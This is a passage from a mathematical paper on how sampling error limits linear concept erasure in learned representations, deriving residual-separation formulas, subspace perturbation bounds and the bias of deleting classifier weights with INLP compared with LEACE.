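Solving the formula for the effective count gives

m = (d − 1)(1/r² − 1/s²)

and n is m/(p(1 − p)). The table shows the number of balanced examples needed to bring the best attainable AUROC down to a chosen level, for a concept strong enough that 1/s² is negligible.

| Best AUROC after erasure | Residual r | Examples per dimension | n at d = 768 | n at d = 4,096 |
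|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.742 | 7 | 5,600 | 30,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.358 | 31 | 24,000 | 128,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.178 | 127 | 97,000 | 519,000 |
| 0.52 | 0.071 | 795 | 610,000 | 3.3 million |
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 3,180 | 2.4 million | 13 million |

The number of examples needed to reach a given residual is proportional to the dimension, so moving from a representation of 768 numbers to one of 4,096 multiplies it by 5.3. It is also inversely proportional to the square of the residual, so reducing the attacker's advantage over chance from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 25 times as many examples.

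The strength of the concept makes little difference to these figures. A concept with s = 1 in 768 dimensions needs 3,068 fewer examples than the table gives, so a target of 0.55 takes 94,000 instead of 97,000. If the target r is at least s, the formula gives zero or a negative number, because the concept already meets the target without erasure.

These samples are large for interpretability research, where people often estimate a concept direction from a few hundred examples. With 500 balanced examples in 4,096 dimensions, the strong-concept limit for r is 5.7. Erasure would leave most of a concept with s = 3 in place, with r = 2.66 and a best AUROC of 0.97.

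### Rare concepts cost more

For unbalanced classes, m is smaller than n/4. The next table uses the same target of 0.55 and dimension of 768, which require an m of about 24,300.

| Share of positives p | Total examples n | Relative to balanced | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97,000 | 1.0 | 48,600 |
| 0.2 | 152,000 | 1.6 | 30,400 |
| 0.1 | 270,000 | 2.8 | 27,000 |
| 0.05 | 511,000 | 5.3 | 25,600 |
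| 0.01 | 2.5 million | 25 | 24,500 |

The quantity m satisfies 1/m = 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives, so it is always less than the size of the smaller class. For a rare concept, m is roughly the number of positives. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, m is 50, and adding negatives can at most double it. If m is held fixed as the concept becomes rarer, the total number of examples needed rises steeply, but the number of positives needed falls towards m.

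Concept activation vectors are directions that interpretability researchers fit between examples of a concept and random examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when the concept examples stay fixed and N random examples vary, the total variance of a difference of means is tr(Σ)/N, which vanishes as N grows. But if the concept examples are themselves a sample from a larger population, they add error that more random examples don't reduce.

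A severe case comes from the chest radiographs of He and colleagues, who designed a variant of LEACE that removes the chest-tube direction separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. For patients without one, they fitted the eraser on thousands of images, but only about 100 showed a tube, so the effective count was just under 100, in 768 dimensions. On new patients in this group, a logistic attacker reached an AUROC of 0.651 after erasure. When He and colleagues instead fitted the eraser on the embeddings to be released, the AUROC fell to 0.502, so almost all of the attacker's success depended on applying the estimated direction to patients outside the fitting sample.

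### Why a trained attacker falls short of the formula

For that group of patients, the strong-concept approximation gives an r of 2.8 and an AUROC of about 0.98, far above 0.651. Some of the gap comes from leaving out 1/s². With an original separation of 2, for example, the full formula would give an AUROC of 0.87. Much of the rest is the shortfall that He and colleagues warn of, which arises because the attacker also learns from limited data. By their split sizes, the attacker's training data held only about 25 images with a tube from this group, and the attacker had to use one set of weights for both groups.

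The classification formula can estimate this shortfall, because the attacker is simply another classifier with a limited sample. After erasure the separation is r and d − 1 dimensions remain. An attacker with effective count m_A who uses the whitened difference between class averages therefore achieves a separation of about

r² / √(r² + (d − 2)/m_A)

where m_A is calculated from the attacker's own training examples. The attacker gets close to r only if m_A·r² is much larger than d. A good eraser makes r small, and so makes the attacker's task hard in the same way that a weak concept makes the eraser's task hard.

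The celebrity photographs test both formulas. He and colleagues divided 161,840 photographs so that each round fitted the eraser on about 93,000 and trained the attacker on about 23,000, again in 768 dimensions. They required each attribute to have at least 5% positives in the data they used for planning. For a strong attribute with balanced classes, the formulas give a best attainable AUROC of 0.551 after erasure, and a trained attacker should reach about 0.523. With 5% positives, these values rise to 0.616 and 0.552. The measured averages were 0.538 to 0.554.

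The formulas give the right order of magnitude, but the measured averages are near the top of the range for trained attackers, or slightly above it. One likely reason is that the set has about 20 photographs of each person, and correlated examples contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Jin and colleagues also found that an attacker's AUROC fell steadily as the fitting sample grew, both in a 1,024-dimensional simulation and on features from a video model.

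### Which dimensions count

In the formula, d is the rank of the within-class covariance, which is the number of independent directions in which the points of a class vary. If 68 of 768 coordinates are exact copies of others, the noise can spread over only 700 dimensions, so d is 700. The formula needs the rank for the population rather than for the fitting sample. A sample of 200 examples spans fewer than 200 directions, but its averages can err in any direction in which the population varies.

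A direction with little variance counts as much toward the dimension as any other, even though a few directions often contain most of a representation's variance. In the video features of Jin and colleagues, the variance along the widest direction was between 91,000 and 310,000 times that along the narrowest. The noise in the class averages is tiny along a narrow direction, but so is the spread of the points, and after whitening their ratio is the same in every direction. An attacker with plenty of data and no regularisation can amplify the narrow directions, but one with a strong penalty on large weights will barely use them, so the effective dimension is lower for that attacker.

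Dimensions that carry no information about the concept also increase the residual. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) describes a similar effect in classifiers. Once a classifier has all the useful features, the signal stops growing, but the penalty for using all p features continues to rise as √p. The residual of a strong concept likewise rises as √(d − 1). Concatenating the outputs of two layers of a network therefore makes a concept harder to erase, even if the second layer adds no information about it.

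If the classes are balanced, the noise covariance is exactly Σ_w/m even without the assumption of a shared covariance, because Σ_w is then the simple average of the two class covariances. The formula underestimates the noise when the rarer class is also the more variable one. Suppose that positives make up 10% of the sample and have twice the standard deviation of the negatives in every direction. With the negatives' variance set to 1, the noise in each coordinate has variance 4/(0.1n) + 1/(0.9n), or about 41/n, whereas the formula gives about 14/n, using the pooled variance of 1.3. If the rarer class is the less variable one, the formula overestimates the noise.

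Jung's result allows for unequal covariances directly, but it concerns the angle in the original coordinates and requires that the variance not be dominated by a few directions. Jung conjectured that a single dominant direction makes the estimate more accurate than the theorem implies. Simulations supported this, but Jung did not prove it. The derivation for r doesn't need the condition on variance, because whitening with the true covariance removes any unevenness.

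The formula also describes only the plain difference between class averages, so it isn't a lower limit for other estimates. In *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory*, Lolas (2020) derives a shrinkage estimator for high-dimensional means in which every coordinate may carry a small part of the signal. Shrinking some directions more than others also changes the angle, and whether this helps or hurts depends on how well the estimator's assumptions match the concept.

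## Principal angles and perturbation bounds for several directions

Many concepts have more than two values, such as a person's occupation or a word's part of speech. With k classes, the eraser removes a concept subspace of up to k − 1 dimensions. Sampling noise can tilt the estimate of that subspace in several ways at once, so a single angle θ no longer describes the error. An attacker can also concentrate on whichever pair of classes the eraser handled worst.

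### Angles between subspaces

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of higher dimension. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each subsequent angle is defined the same way, but with each new vector perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. Two subspaces of dimension q have q principal angles. In practice, no search is needed, because the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀÛ, where the columns of U and Û are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces.

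Suppose the true concept subspace is the horizontal plane in three dimensions, with basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the estimated plane has basis (0.707, 0.354, 0.612) and (−0.707, 0.354, 0.612). The matrix UᵀÛ then has rows (0.707, −0.707) and (0.354, 0.354), and its singular values are 1 and 0.5. The principal angles are therefore 0° and 60°, which means the planes share a line and one is tilted 60° about it. The angles between corresponding basis vectors, 45° and 69°, are a poor measure of the error because they depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

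The distance between two subspaces can also be expressed through their projections P and P̂. The norm ‖A‖ of a matrix A is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Drineas and Ipsen (2018) recall in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximations Do Not Need a Singular Value Gap* that, for subspaces of equal dimension, ‖P − P̂‖ is the sine of the largest principal angle. In the example, this sine is 0.87. Other work uses the sum of the squared entries of P − P̂. Seiter, Fries and colleagues (2026) show in *Anchor PCA* that this sum equals 2q minus twice the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles, or 4 − 2(1 + 0.25) = 1.5 here. The first measure depends only on the worst direction, while the second adds up the error over all directions.

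### One identity and two bounds

From here on, let M be the matrix whose columns are k − 1 whitened differences between class means, for example between each other class and a common reference class. (Earlier, M was the eraser's matrix.) The fitting sample gives M + E, where E is the noise, and P̂ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of M + E.

*LEACE* contains the condition for guardedness with any number of classes: the eraser must send every column of the cross-covariance between representation and label to zero. On the fitting sample, those columns span the same subspace as the estimated differences. So (I − P̂)(M + E) = 0, and the identity from the binary case carries over:

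(I − P̂)M = −(I − P̂)E

A projection never lengthens a vector, which gives a bound on the signal left in the population:

‖(I − P̂)M‖ ≤ ‖E‖

A bound on the angle takes one more step. If the columns of M are linearly independent, the true projection is P = MM⁺, where the pseudoinverse M⁺ has norm 1/σ_min(M), one over the smallest singular value of M. Therefore

‖sin Θ‖ = ‖(I − P̂)P‖ = ‖(I − P̂)MM⁺‖ ≤ ‖E‖ / σ_min(M)

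where Θ collects the principal angles. This is the form that a theorem published by Wedin in 1972 takes when the eraser removes every direction in the estimate. The denominator is an eigengap. It is the distance between the smallest singular value of the true differences and the singular values left out of the estimate, which are all zero here.

The bound on the residual has no such denominator. It also applies to each pair of classes separately. The residual separation of a pair is at most the whitened length of the noise in that pair's difference, regardless of the distances between the other classes.

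The two bounds diverge when one contrast is much weaker than another. For example, suppose M has columns (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0, 0), so its singular values are 2 and 0.2. Suppose also that the noise matrix E has columns (0, 0, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.3), so ‖E‖ is 0.3.

| | Strong contrast | Weak contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Separation before erasure | 2 | 0.2 |
| Length of the noise | 0.3 | 0.3 |
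| Principal angle | 8.5° | 56° |
| Residual separation | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Best AUROC before erasure | 0.921 | 0.556 |
| Best AUROC after erasure | 0.583 | 0.547 |

The eraser has the weak direction badly wrong, yet the weak contrast leaves less signal than the strong one. This is because noise can turn a direction a long way only if the differences along it are small, and small differences can't contribute much to the residual. Wedin's bound for this example is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. The residual bound is 0.3, almost exactly the larger of the two residuals.

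Drineas and Ipsen prove inequalities that connect the two quantities. When the columns of M are linearly independent, they reduce to

σ_min(M) · ‖sin Θ‖ ≤ ‖(I − P̂)M‖ ≤ ‖M‖ · ‖sin Θ‖

If all the singular values are equal, the two ends of the range are equal and the largest angle determines the residual. The simplest such case is a binary concept, for which r = s · sin θ. In the example, the ends are 0.17 and 1.66, so someone who knew only the largest angle couldn't tell a nearly complete erasure from a nearly useless one. For a concept with several classes, a report of the principal angles should also give the strengths of the contrasts.

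### Removing only the strongest directions

An eraser can remove only the strongest of the estimated directions. Shao and colleagues use the singular values of the estimated cross-covariance matrix to choose how many directions SAL removes. They set a threshold α and remove the first j directions, where j is the smallest number for which σ₁/σ_{j+1} exceeds α.

The residual bound then gains a term. Let P̂ project onto the first j left singular vectors of M + E. Now (I − P̂)(M + E) is no longer zero; its norm is the first omitted singular value of the estimate. By Weyl's inequality, adding E to a matrix changes none of its singular values by more than ‖E‖. Hence

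‖(I − P̂)M‖ ≤ σ_{j+1}(M + E) + ‖E‖ ≤ σ_{j+1}(M) + 2‖E‖

Drineas and Ipsen prove this bound, again without any condition on the gap between σ_j and σ_{j+1}. If those two values are nearly equal, the direction estimated from the sample may well be the wrong one of the two, but the mistake matters little because both directions contain nearly the same amount of signal. The noise terms vanish as the fitting sample grows, while σ_{j+1}(M) remains.

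In the four-dimensional example, the estimated singular values are 2.02 and 0.36. Their ratio is 5.6, so with a threshold of 5 the eraser would remove only the first direction. The weak contrast would then keep its full separation of 0.2 instead of falling to 0.17. The bound allows a residual of 0.8, but the largest actual residual is still 0.30. The population ratio is 10. The estimate is lower because noise inflates a small singular value proportionally more than a large one. With a threshold of 8, the eraser would therefore remove both directions if it used the sample values, but only one if it used the population values.

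That example applied the rule to whitened differences, but SAL uses the raw cross-covariance, whose singular values measure covariance with the label rather than separation between classes. Each class's column in this matrix is the offset of its mean from the overall mean, multiplied by the class's frequency, so a rare class can have a short column even when its mean is far from the others. In an example with three classes that each have identity covariance, two make up 49.5% of the data each and differ by 1 along the first axis. The third makes up 1% and lies 5 units from both along the second axis. The singular values are 0.35 and 0.06, a ratio of 5.8. At a threshold of 5, SAL removes only the first axis and leaves the rare class five standard deviations from the rest, even if the population is known exactly.

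Truncation makes more sense when the true class means occupy fewer dimensions than the number of classes permits. For instance, if the means of ten age bands lie along a line, the population matrix M has rank one, although noise gives its estimate rank nine. Removing one direction instead of nine preserves more of the representation, and since σ₂(M) is zero, the residual is at most 2‖E‖. Luo, Han and Zhang (2020), in *A Schatten-q Low-rank Matrix Perturbation Analysis via Perturbation Projection Error Bound*, extend this to other matrix norms, including the Frobenius norm. If M has rank j and the eraser removes j directions, their bound depends on only the j largest singular values of the noise. This matters for the Frobenius norm because nine columns of random noise have about nine times the squared norm of one column.

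### The Davis–Kahan theorem

Some erasers take their directions from the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, such as a covariance matrix, instead of from differences between class means. The standard tool for them is a theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, state it in the form that statisticians use. Let A be a symmetric population matrix and Â its sample estimate. Sort the eigenvalues of each, and keep the same block of consecutive eigenvectors from both. Then

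‖sin Θ‖ ≤ ‖Â − A‖ / gap

where the gap is the smallest distance between the range of the population eigenvalues kept and any sample eigenvalue left out.

This mixture of population and sample quantities is inconvenient. Someone who assumes that the population eigenvalues are well separated must still prove that the sample eigenvalues don't stray into the gap. Yu and colleagues found papers that had simply used a version with a population gap, without justification. They supplied the missing proof at the price of a factor of 2. For a single eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_j, their variant is

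sin θ ≤ 2‖Â − A‖ / min(λ_{j−1} − λ_j, λ_j − λ_{j+1})

and every eigenvalue in it belongs to the population. For several eigenvectors, they bound the root of the summed squared sines in the same way, with the noise measured to match. They also give a version for the singular vectors of rectangular matrices, where Wedin's general theorem has the same mixed gap.

The factor of 2 can't be reduced in general. In two dimensions, let A be diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and let Â be diagonal with entries 2 − ε and 2 for a tiny ε > 0. The leading eigenvector of A points along the first axis and that of Â along the second, so the sine is 1. The noise has norm 1 + ε and the gap is 2, so the variant gives a bound of 1 + ε. Without the factor of 2, the bound would be about 0.5, which is less than the true sine. But if Â is A rotated by a small angle, the variant gives twice the true sine.

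### A test on a binary concept

The true angle is easy to calculate in a simulation by Jin and colleagues. The representation has 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates, and the label is the sign of the first one. The positive half of a standard normal distribution has mean √(2/π), so the class means differ by 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.596 along the first axis and are equal along the others. The largest fitting sample had 8,000 balanced examples, which gives an effective count m of 2,000. The noise in the estimated difference therefore has a typical length of √(1,024/2,000), or about 0.72.

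With a single difference, the direct bound derived above is the length of the noise divided by the length of δ. The eigenvector theorems need a symmetric matrix whose leading eigenvector is δ, and the simplest choice is δδᵀ. It has one non-zero eigenvalue, ‖δ‖², which is also the gap. The theorems hold in any fixed coordinate system, so the table gives typical values before and after whitening. (Each class contains only half of the bell curve on the first coordinate, which leaves a within-class variance of 0.36 there, so whitening lengthens δ.)

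| | Original coordinates | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the true difference | 1.60 | 2.65 |
| True sine of the angle | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Direct bound | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Davis–Kahan applied to δδᵀ | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Yu–Wang–Samworth variant applied to δδᵀ | 1.12 | 0.62 |

The direct bound is within 10% of the true value. In 1,024 dimensions almost all the noise is perpendicular to δ, so the bound nearly equals the tangent of the angle, which is close to the sine when the angle is moderate. The variant gives 1.12 in the original coordinates, which doesn't exclude an estimate perpendicular to the true direction. After whitening it excludes that case but is still 2.4 times too large.

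Part of the loss comes from replacing δ with δδᵀ, since the noise in δ̂δ̂ᵀ contains the square of ξ as well as ξ itself. The rest comes from the factor of 2, which brings no benefit here because δ̂δ̂ᵀ has rank one, so the sample eigenvalues left out are exactly zero and can't fall in the gap. An eigenvector theorem is an unnecessary step for an eraser built on differences between class means.

With 100,000 balanced examples, the true sine in the original coordinates is 0.126, the direct bound is 0.127 and the variant gives 0.27. All three shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a larger sample narrows the difference but leaves the variant's bound about twice as large as the true sine.

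### Rates, worst cases and predictions

For many purposes, only the rate matters. Rohe, Chatterjee and Yu (2011), in *Spectral Clustering and the High-Dimensional Stochastic Blockmodel*, study a method that finds communities in a network from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from its links. The matrix does not converge to its population version in the norm they need, so they prove that its square does, and the Davis–Kahan theorem then implies that the eigenvectors converge. They use this to bound the number of nodes assigned to the wrong community. For this they need the bound from the theorem to shrink towards zero, which a factor of 2 doesn't affect.

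The bounds also hold for every noise matrix of a given size. They don't require independent examples, normal distributions or equal class covariances, whereas an average-case formula can be wrong when such assumptions fail. In the opening two-dimensional example, δ was (2, 0) and noise of length 1 perpendicular to δ left a residual of 0.89. Noise of the same length in the direction (−0.5, 0.87) shortens the estimate as well as turning it, and the residual reaches the bound of exactly 1, the length of the noise. Luo and colleagues construct matrices that come arbitrarily close to their bound on the error of a low-rank estimate, measured by the largest singular value, among other norms. They also prove that no other estimator can improve on the truncated singular value decomposition by more than a constant factor in the worst case over all matrices of that rank.

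Sampling noise is rarely as harmful as the worst case, and a separate literature uses this to obtain better bounds. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) improves the classical bounds for random noise. *Matrices with Gaussian noise* (2018) notes that the classical approach to the first j singular directions is reliable only if the noise is much smaller than σ_j − σ_{j+1}, and proves new results for low-rank matrices. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) obtains nearly optimal bounds when the entries of the noise are independent and identically distributed. These refinements matter most for truncated erasers. The kept and omitted directions are confused only if noise mixes them, and random noise in a high-dimensional space has only a small component inside any fixed subspace of a few dimensions.

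Most of the bounds fail as predictions of leakage. The residual bound does best. In the simulation by Jin and colleagues, it limits r to about 0.72 after whitening, while the average-case formula from the previous section gives 0.69. But for a weak concept, the residual bound can exceed the original separation, as the strong-concept formula can. Bounds on the angle do worse because converting an angle into a residual requires multiplying by the strongest contrast. For the contrasts of 2 and 0.2, this conversion allows a residual of 2, which is as large as the stronger contrast before erasure.

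Even an exact r would give only an upper bound on an attacker's AUROC. The value of 0.69 corresponds to a best AUROC of 0.69, but the attacker that Jin and colleagues trained on 2,000 erased examples reached 0.572. The earlier formula for an attacker with limited data gives a close value, 0.58.

### The residual for several balanced classes

An average-case calculation for k classes follows the same steps as the binary one. Suppose that the n fitting examples are independent, that each class has n/k of them, and that all classes share one covariance. After whitening, each coordinate of a class average has variance k/n, and each coordinate of the difference between two class averages has variance 2k/n. If the contrasts are strong, the estimated subspace is close to the true one, and erasure deletes k − 1 dimensions of this noise. The noise in the other d − k + 1 dimensions becomes the residual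 separation of the pair:

r² ≈ 2k(d − k + 1)/n

When k = 2, this equals 4(d − 1)/n, the strong-concept limit from the previous section. The table applies it to a 768-dimensional representation.

| Classes k | Examples per class at n = 10,000 | Residual r for each pair | Best AUROC for each pair | n for an AUROC of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.652 | 97,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.732 | 242,000 |
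| 10 | 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.808 | 481,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 2.68 | 0.971 | 2.3 million |

A fitting sample large enough for two classes can be far too small for fifty, because the number of examples per class is what matters. Every row of the last column works out to between 45,000 and 49,000 examples per class. Examples of a third class barely help to erase the difference between the first two, because they contain no information about either of their means once the covariance is known.

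The last row needs caution, because the formula assumes separations well above the residual it predicts. If all classes are equally far apart, with separation s between any two, weak contrasts change the result just as they do for a binary concept:

1/r² ≈ 1/s² + n/(2k(d − k + 1))

For fifty classes with s = 3 and 10,000 examples, r is then 2.0 rather than 2.68, and the best AUROC for a pair falls only from 0.983 to 0.921. If the separations differ, the same correction applies along each singular direction of the class means, as long as d is much larger than k. In the four-dimensional example, the noise happened to be exactly perpendicular to every true difference, so the weak contrast fell from 0.2 to 0.17 and the strong one from 2 to 0.30.

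For strong contrasts between classes of unequal size, 2k/n becomes 1/n_i + 1/n_j, where n_i and n_j are the sizes of the two classes. As with a binary concept, the rarer class contributes most of this sum. For example, among ten classes in 768 dimensions, a pair with 100 and 5,000 examples has a limiting r of 2.8.

The residual also depends on which comparison the attacker makes. Distinguishing one class from all the others combined is a binary problem with p = 1/k, and the noise in the average of the others is small. With ten balanced classes and 10,000 examples, r is 0.92 for one class against the rest and 1.23 for a pair, which gives AUROCs of 0.742 and 0.808. An audit that tests only one class against the rest will therefore understate how well an attacker can distinguish two classes after ruling out the others.

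## Erasers that remove classifier weights or principal components

The erasers described so far take their directions from differences between class means, which are exact with unlimited data. Directions can also come from the weights of a trained classifier, or from the principal components of a set of vectors (the directions along which the vectors vary most). Both kinds have sampling error, often more than a difference of means does. Both can also be biased, converging to the wrong direction as the fitting sample grows.

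### Why deleting a classifier's weights leaves signal

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes each point's component along the classifier's weight vector w. That classifier now gives every point the same score. INLP repeats both steps on the resulting points until a new classifier does no better than chance.

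After the first deletion, a refitted attacker can use any weights v with v·w = 0. For guardedness, the deleted direction would have to be δ, but w usually points elsewhere:

w ∝ Σ_w⁻¹ δ

Linear discriminant analysis and least squares without a penalty both give weights w proportional to Σ_w⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ_w is the within-class covariance. Logistic regression with unlimited data does too if both classes are normal with the same covariance. The inverse covariance shrinks the weights on coordinates that vary widely within a class and enlarges the weights on those that vary little. This helps prediction, but it turns w away from δ unless δ is an eigenvector of Σ_w.

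If two uncorrelated coordinates have within-class standard deviations of 3 and 1, and the concept shifts each coordinate's mean by one standard deviation, then δ = (3, 1) and the classifier's weights are proportional to (1, 3). Even with the population known exactly, deleting the weight direction leaves the direction (3, −1), along which the class means still differ by 2.53 and each class has a standard deviation of 2.86. The separation falls from 1.41 to 0.88 standard deviations, and the best AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.73. Deleting δ instead would have left no separation between the classes.

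The general formula is the one for r² given earlier, with w in place of the estimated difference:

r² = s² − (δᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ w)² / (wᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ w)

Kantorovich's inequality limits the share of s that survives to at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest within-class variance to the smallest. In the example, κ is 9, so up to 80% could have survived, and 62% did. For video features with variance ratios in the tens of thousands or more, the limit is nearly 100%.

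### One direction, two deletions

Jin and colleagues built a case in which this bias changes the number of deletions INLP makes. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let the label be the sign of S, and let the representation be

X = (S + aN, N)

The number a sets how much of the irrelevant variable N is mixed into the first coordinate. The class means differ only in that coordinate, so δ points along (1, 0) for every a. Deleting the first coordinate leaves N, which contains no information about the label, so one deletion is always enough.

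INLP finds that deletion only if a = 0. The best linear predictor subtracts a times the second coordinate from the first, which recovers S exactly, so its weights are (1, −a). Deleting them leaves a single coordinate proportional to

aS + (1 + a²)N

If a isn't zero, this coordinate still covaries with the label. INLP then trains a second classifier and removes the direction of its weights too, which leaves nothing of the two-dimensional representation. Jin and colleagues prove that INLP removes one direction when a = 0 and two for every other a, although the representations for different values of a are invertible transformations of each other and contain the same information.

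The surviving signal is modest. The share of the label's variance that the best linear predictor can explain after the first deletion is

R² = (2/π)a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²)

This peaks at 0.127, when a = 1. In the units used so far, the separation falls from 2.65 to 0.76, and the best AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.70. A quadratic penalty on the classifier's weights reduces the bias because it turns the weights towards δ. With a penalty of weight 10 in the construction's units, R² at a = 1 is 0.004. The theorem still gives a count of two, since it covers every finite penalty, but few practical stopping rules would detect such a small remainder.

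The number of deleted directions can grow further when the classifier has more outputs. Many studies predict two numbers, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, and delete all the classifier's weight vectors in each round. Jin and colleagues prove that for such a target the number of deleted directions rises from two to four, the whole space, as soon as a differs from zero. They also mixed eight independent variables, two of which determined the target, and deleted one direction at a time. INLP stopped after two deletions when the mixing was a pure rotation, but deleted all eight directions in every trial when the mixing stretched some directions at least three times as much as others.

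*Null It Out* describes gender in word embeddings as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions. Its main experiment resembles the construction above. It labels words using only the direction from "she" to "he", taking the 7,500 words with the largest projections towards "he", the 7,500 with the largest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. Deleting ten differences between gendered word pairs, including the one between "she" and "he", removed the direction that defined the labels, but a linear classifier could still tell the two genders apart with 80.7% accuracy. The other directions are correlated with the deleted one, just as the second coordinate is correlated with the first in X. Ten rounds of INLP reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%. But the means of three classes span at most two dimensions, so two well-chosen directions would have been enough for guardedness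 on that fitting sample.

### The bias in finite runs

Jin and colleagues ran the two-output version of the procedure on finite samples. The target was the sine and cosine of a random angle, N had two coordinates of matching variance, and the mixing was the same as before. They trained each linear predictor for 100 passes over the data with the Adam optimiser. A deletion counted only if the predictor reached an R² of at least 0.1 on held-out data and a mean angular error of at most 80 degrees. The table shows the share of 20 runs that made a second deletion.

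| Mixing a | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 4,000 | R² after first deletion, population | R² measured at n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 35% | 100% | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 40% | 75% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 100% | 0.138 | 0.132 |

The population column follows from the surviving coordinate above. Since S and N now have equal variance and the target is S itself, R² is a²/(a² + (1 + a²)²). The measurements are within 0.006 of this value. For a = 0.25, the predicted R² is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1, which explains why all of those runs stopped after one deletion at n = 4,000.

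The bias and the finite-sample error behave in opposite ways as n grows. Without mixing, any second deletion is spurious. In that case, 45% of runs made a second deletion at n = 500, and none did at n = 1,000. With mixing of 0.5 or more, every run made a second deletion at n = 4,000.

The spurious deletions probably come from too few optimiser steps rather than from sampling error in the usual sense. The target is an exact linear function of the representation, so least squares would recover the right weights from a few examples. But Adam changes each weight by roughly its learning rate per step, here 0.001, and a fixed number of passes over a small sample gives few steps. With 400 training examples in batches of 128, it takes 400 steps, so a weight can move by about 0.4 when it may need to reach 1. With 800 examples it takes 700 steps. The predictors at n = 500 were therefore probably still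 some way from the best fit, and INLP deleted the wrong directions. Jin and colleagues say that stopping in finite runs depends on both the sample and the optimiser.

The LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* reports a similar puzzle in GPT-2. A classifier predicted gender from the model's activations with 95% accuracy, and a new classifier still reached 90% after the direction of the first one's weights was deleted. RLACE, a method that trains the projection and the classifier against each other, found a single direction whose deletion reduced accuracy to about 50%. This direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the first classifier's weights. Ravfogel, the first author of both INLP and RLACE, replied that INLP needs to delete many dimensions for its training set as well as for held-out data.

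This reply is strong evidence that the large counts are not mainly due to a failure to generalise. Removing the direction between the class means would equalise those means on the training set in one step, so the extra rounds come from choosing other directions. The post's author later credited Haghighatkhah and colleagues with a satisfying explanation. In their comparison, one mean projection removed linear separability and changed the space less than INLP did.

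### Sampling error in the weights

Even without bias, classifier weights are noisier than a difference of means. If the within-class covariance is the identity, w and δ are parallel in the population. But a classifier that whitens with an estimated covariance doesn't know this, and the error in the covariance turns its weights. Dobriban and Wager's extra factor of √(1 − d/n), which doesn't affect mean projection or LEACE, therefore applies to an eraser that deletes the weights. The squared cosine of the angle between the true difference and the estimated weights is then about

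(1 − d/n) · m·s² / (m·s² + d − 1)

The table compares the two deletions in 768 dimensions with 10,000 balanced fitting examples.

| Separation s | r after deleting the mean difference | r after deleting the weights | Best AUROC, mean difference | Best AUROC, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.634 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.647 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.651 | 0.807 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 2.28 | 0.652 | 0.947 |

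A stronger concept reduces the error from the class averages but not the error from the covariance. The angle never falls below arcsin √(d/n), about 16 degrees here, so the residual of a strong concept grows in proportion to s, whereas with the mean difference it levels off.

These figures are for the first deletion only. If INLP continues until the class averages of the fitting sample coincide, the deleted subspace must contain δ̂. A linear attacker can then do no better in the population than after mean projection, and may do somewhat worse, because the extra deletions also remove noise. If those extra directions are unrelated to the concept, deleting 300 of 768 dimensions lowers r by about 22% for a strong concept, the same as deleting δ̂ and 299 random directions would.

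The evidence is mixed on whether so many deletions damage the representations. In *Null It Out*, 35 rounds of removal on word embeddings raised the correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. But on biographies encoded by the language model BERT, removing the weights of 300 classifiers reduced the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 80.9% to 75.2%. The paper also lists as a limitation its assumption that the training data are numerous enough and come from the same distribution as the test data.

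Whitening before the deletion removes the bias. In whitened coordinates the within-class covariance is the identity, so the weights point along the mean difference. Deleting that direction and mapping back to the original coordinates gives LEACE. The same holds for sample estimates if the classifier has no penalty, and the residual is then the same as for any other eraser that deletes δ̂. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that any invertible change of coordinates preserves the whole sequence of deletions, including their number, if the measure of angles and the classifier's penalty are transformed to match.

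One comparison of the two procedures used a video model's features of photographs, with hand contact as the concept. Deleting one classifier direction in standardised coordinates left an AUROC of 0.827, and deleting ten left 0.598. In coordinates whitened with a regularised covariance estimate, one deletion left 0.586 and ten left 0.494. On this data, ten deletions in standardised coordinates left about the same AUROC as one deletion after whitening.

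### Principal components of paired differences

Another family of methods starts from matched pairs, such as two sentences that differ only in the concept. Subtracting one representation from the other gives a difference vector for each pair. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common way to find a direction for controlling a language model, which is to take the first principal component of these difference vectors, but uses their simple average for its own vectors. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, also uses the normalised difference of class means rather than a principal component. *Null It Out* describes an early debiasing method that deleted the leading principal components of differences such as "he" minus "she".

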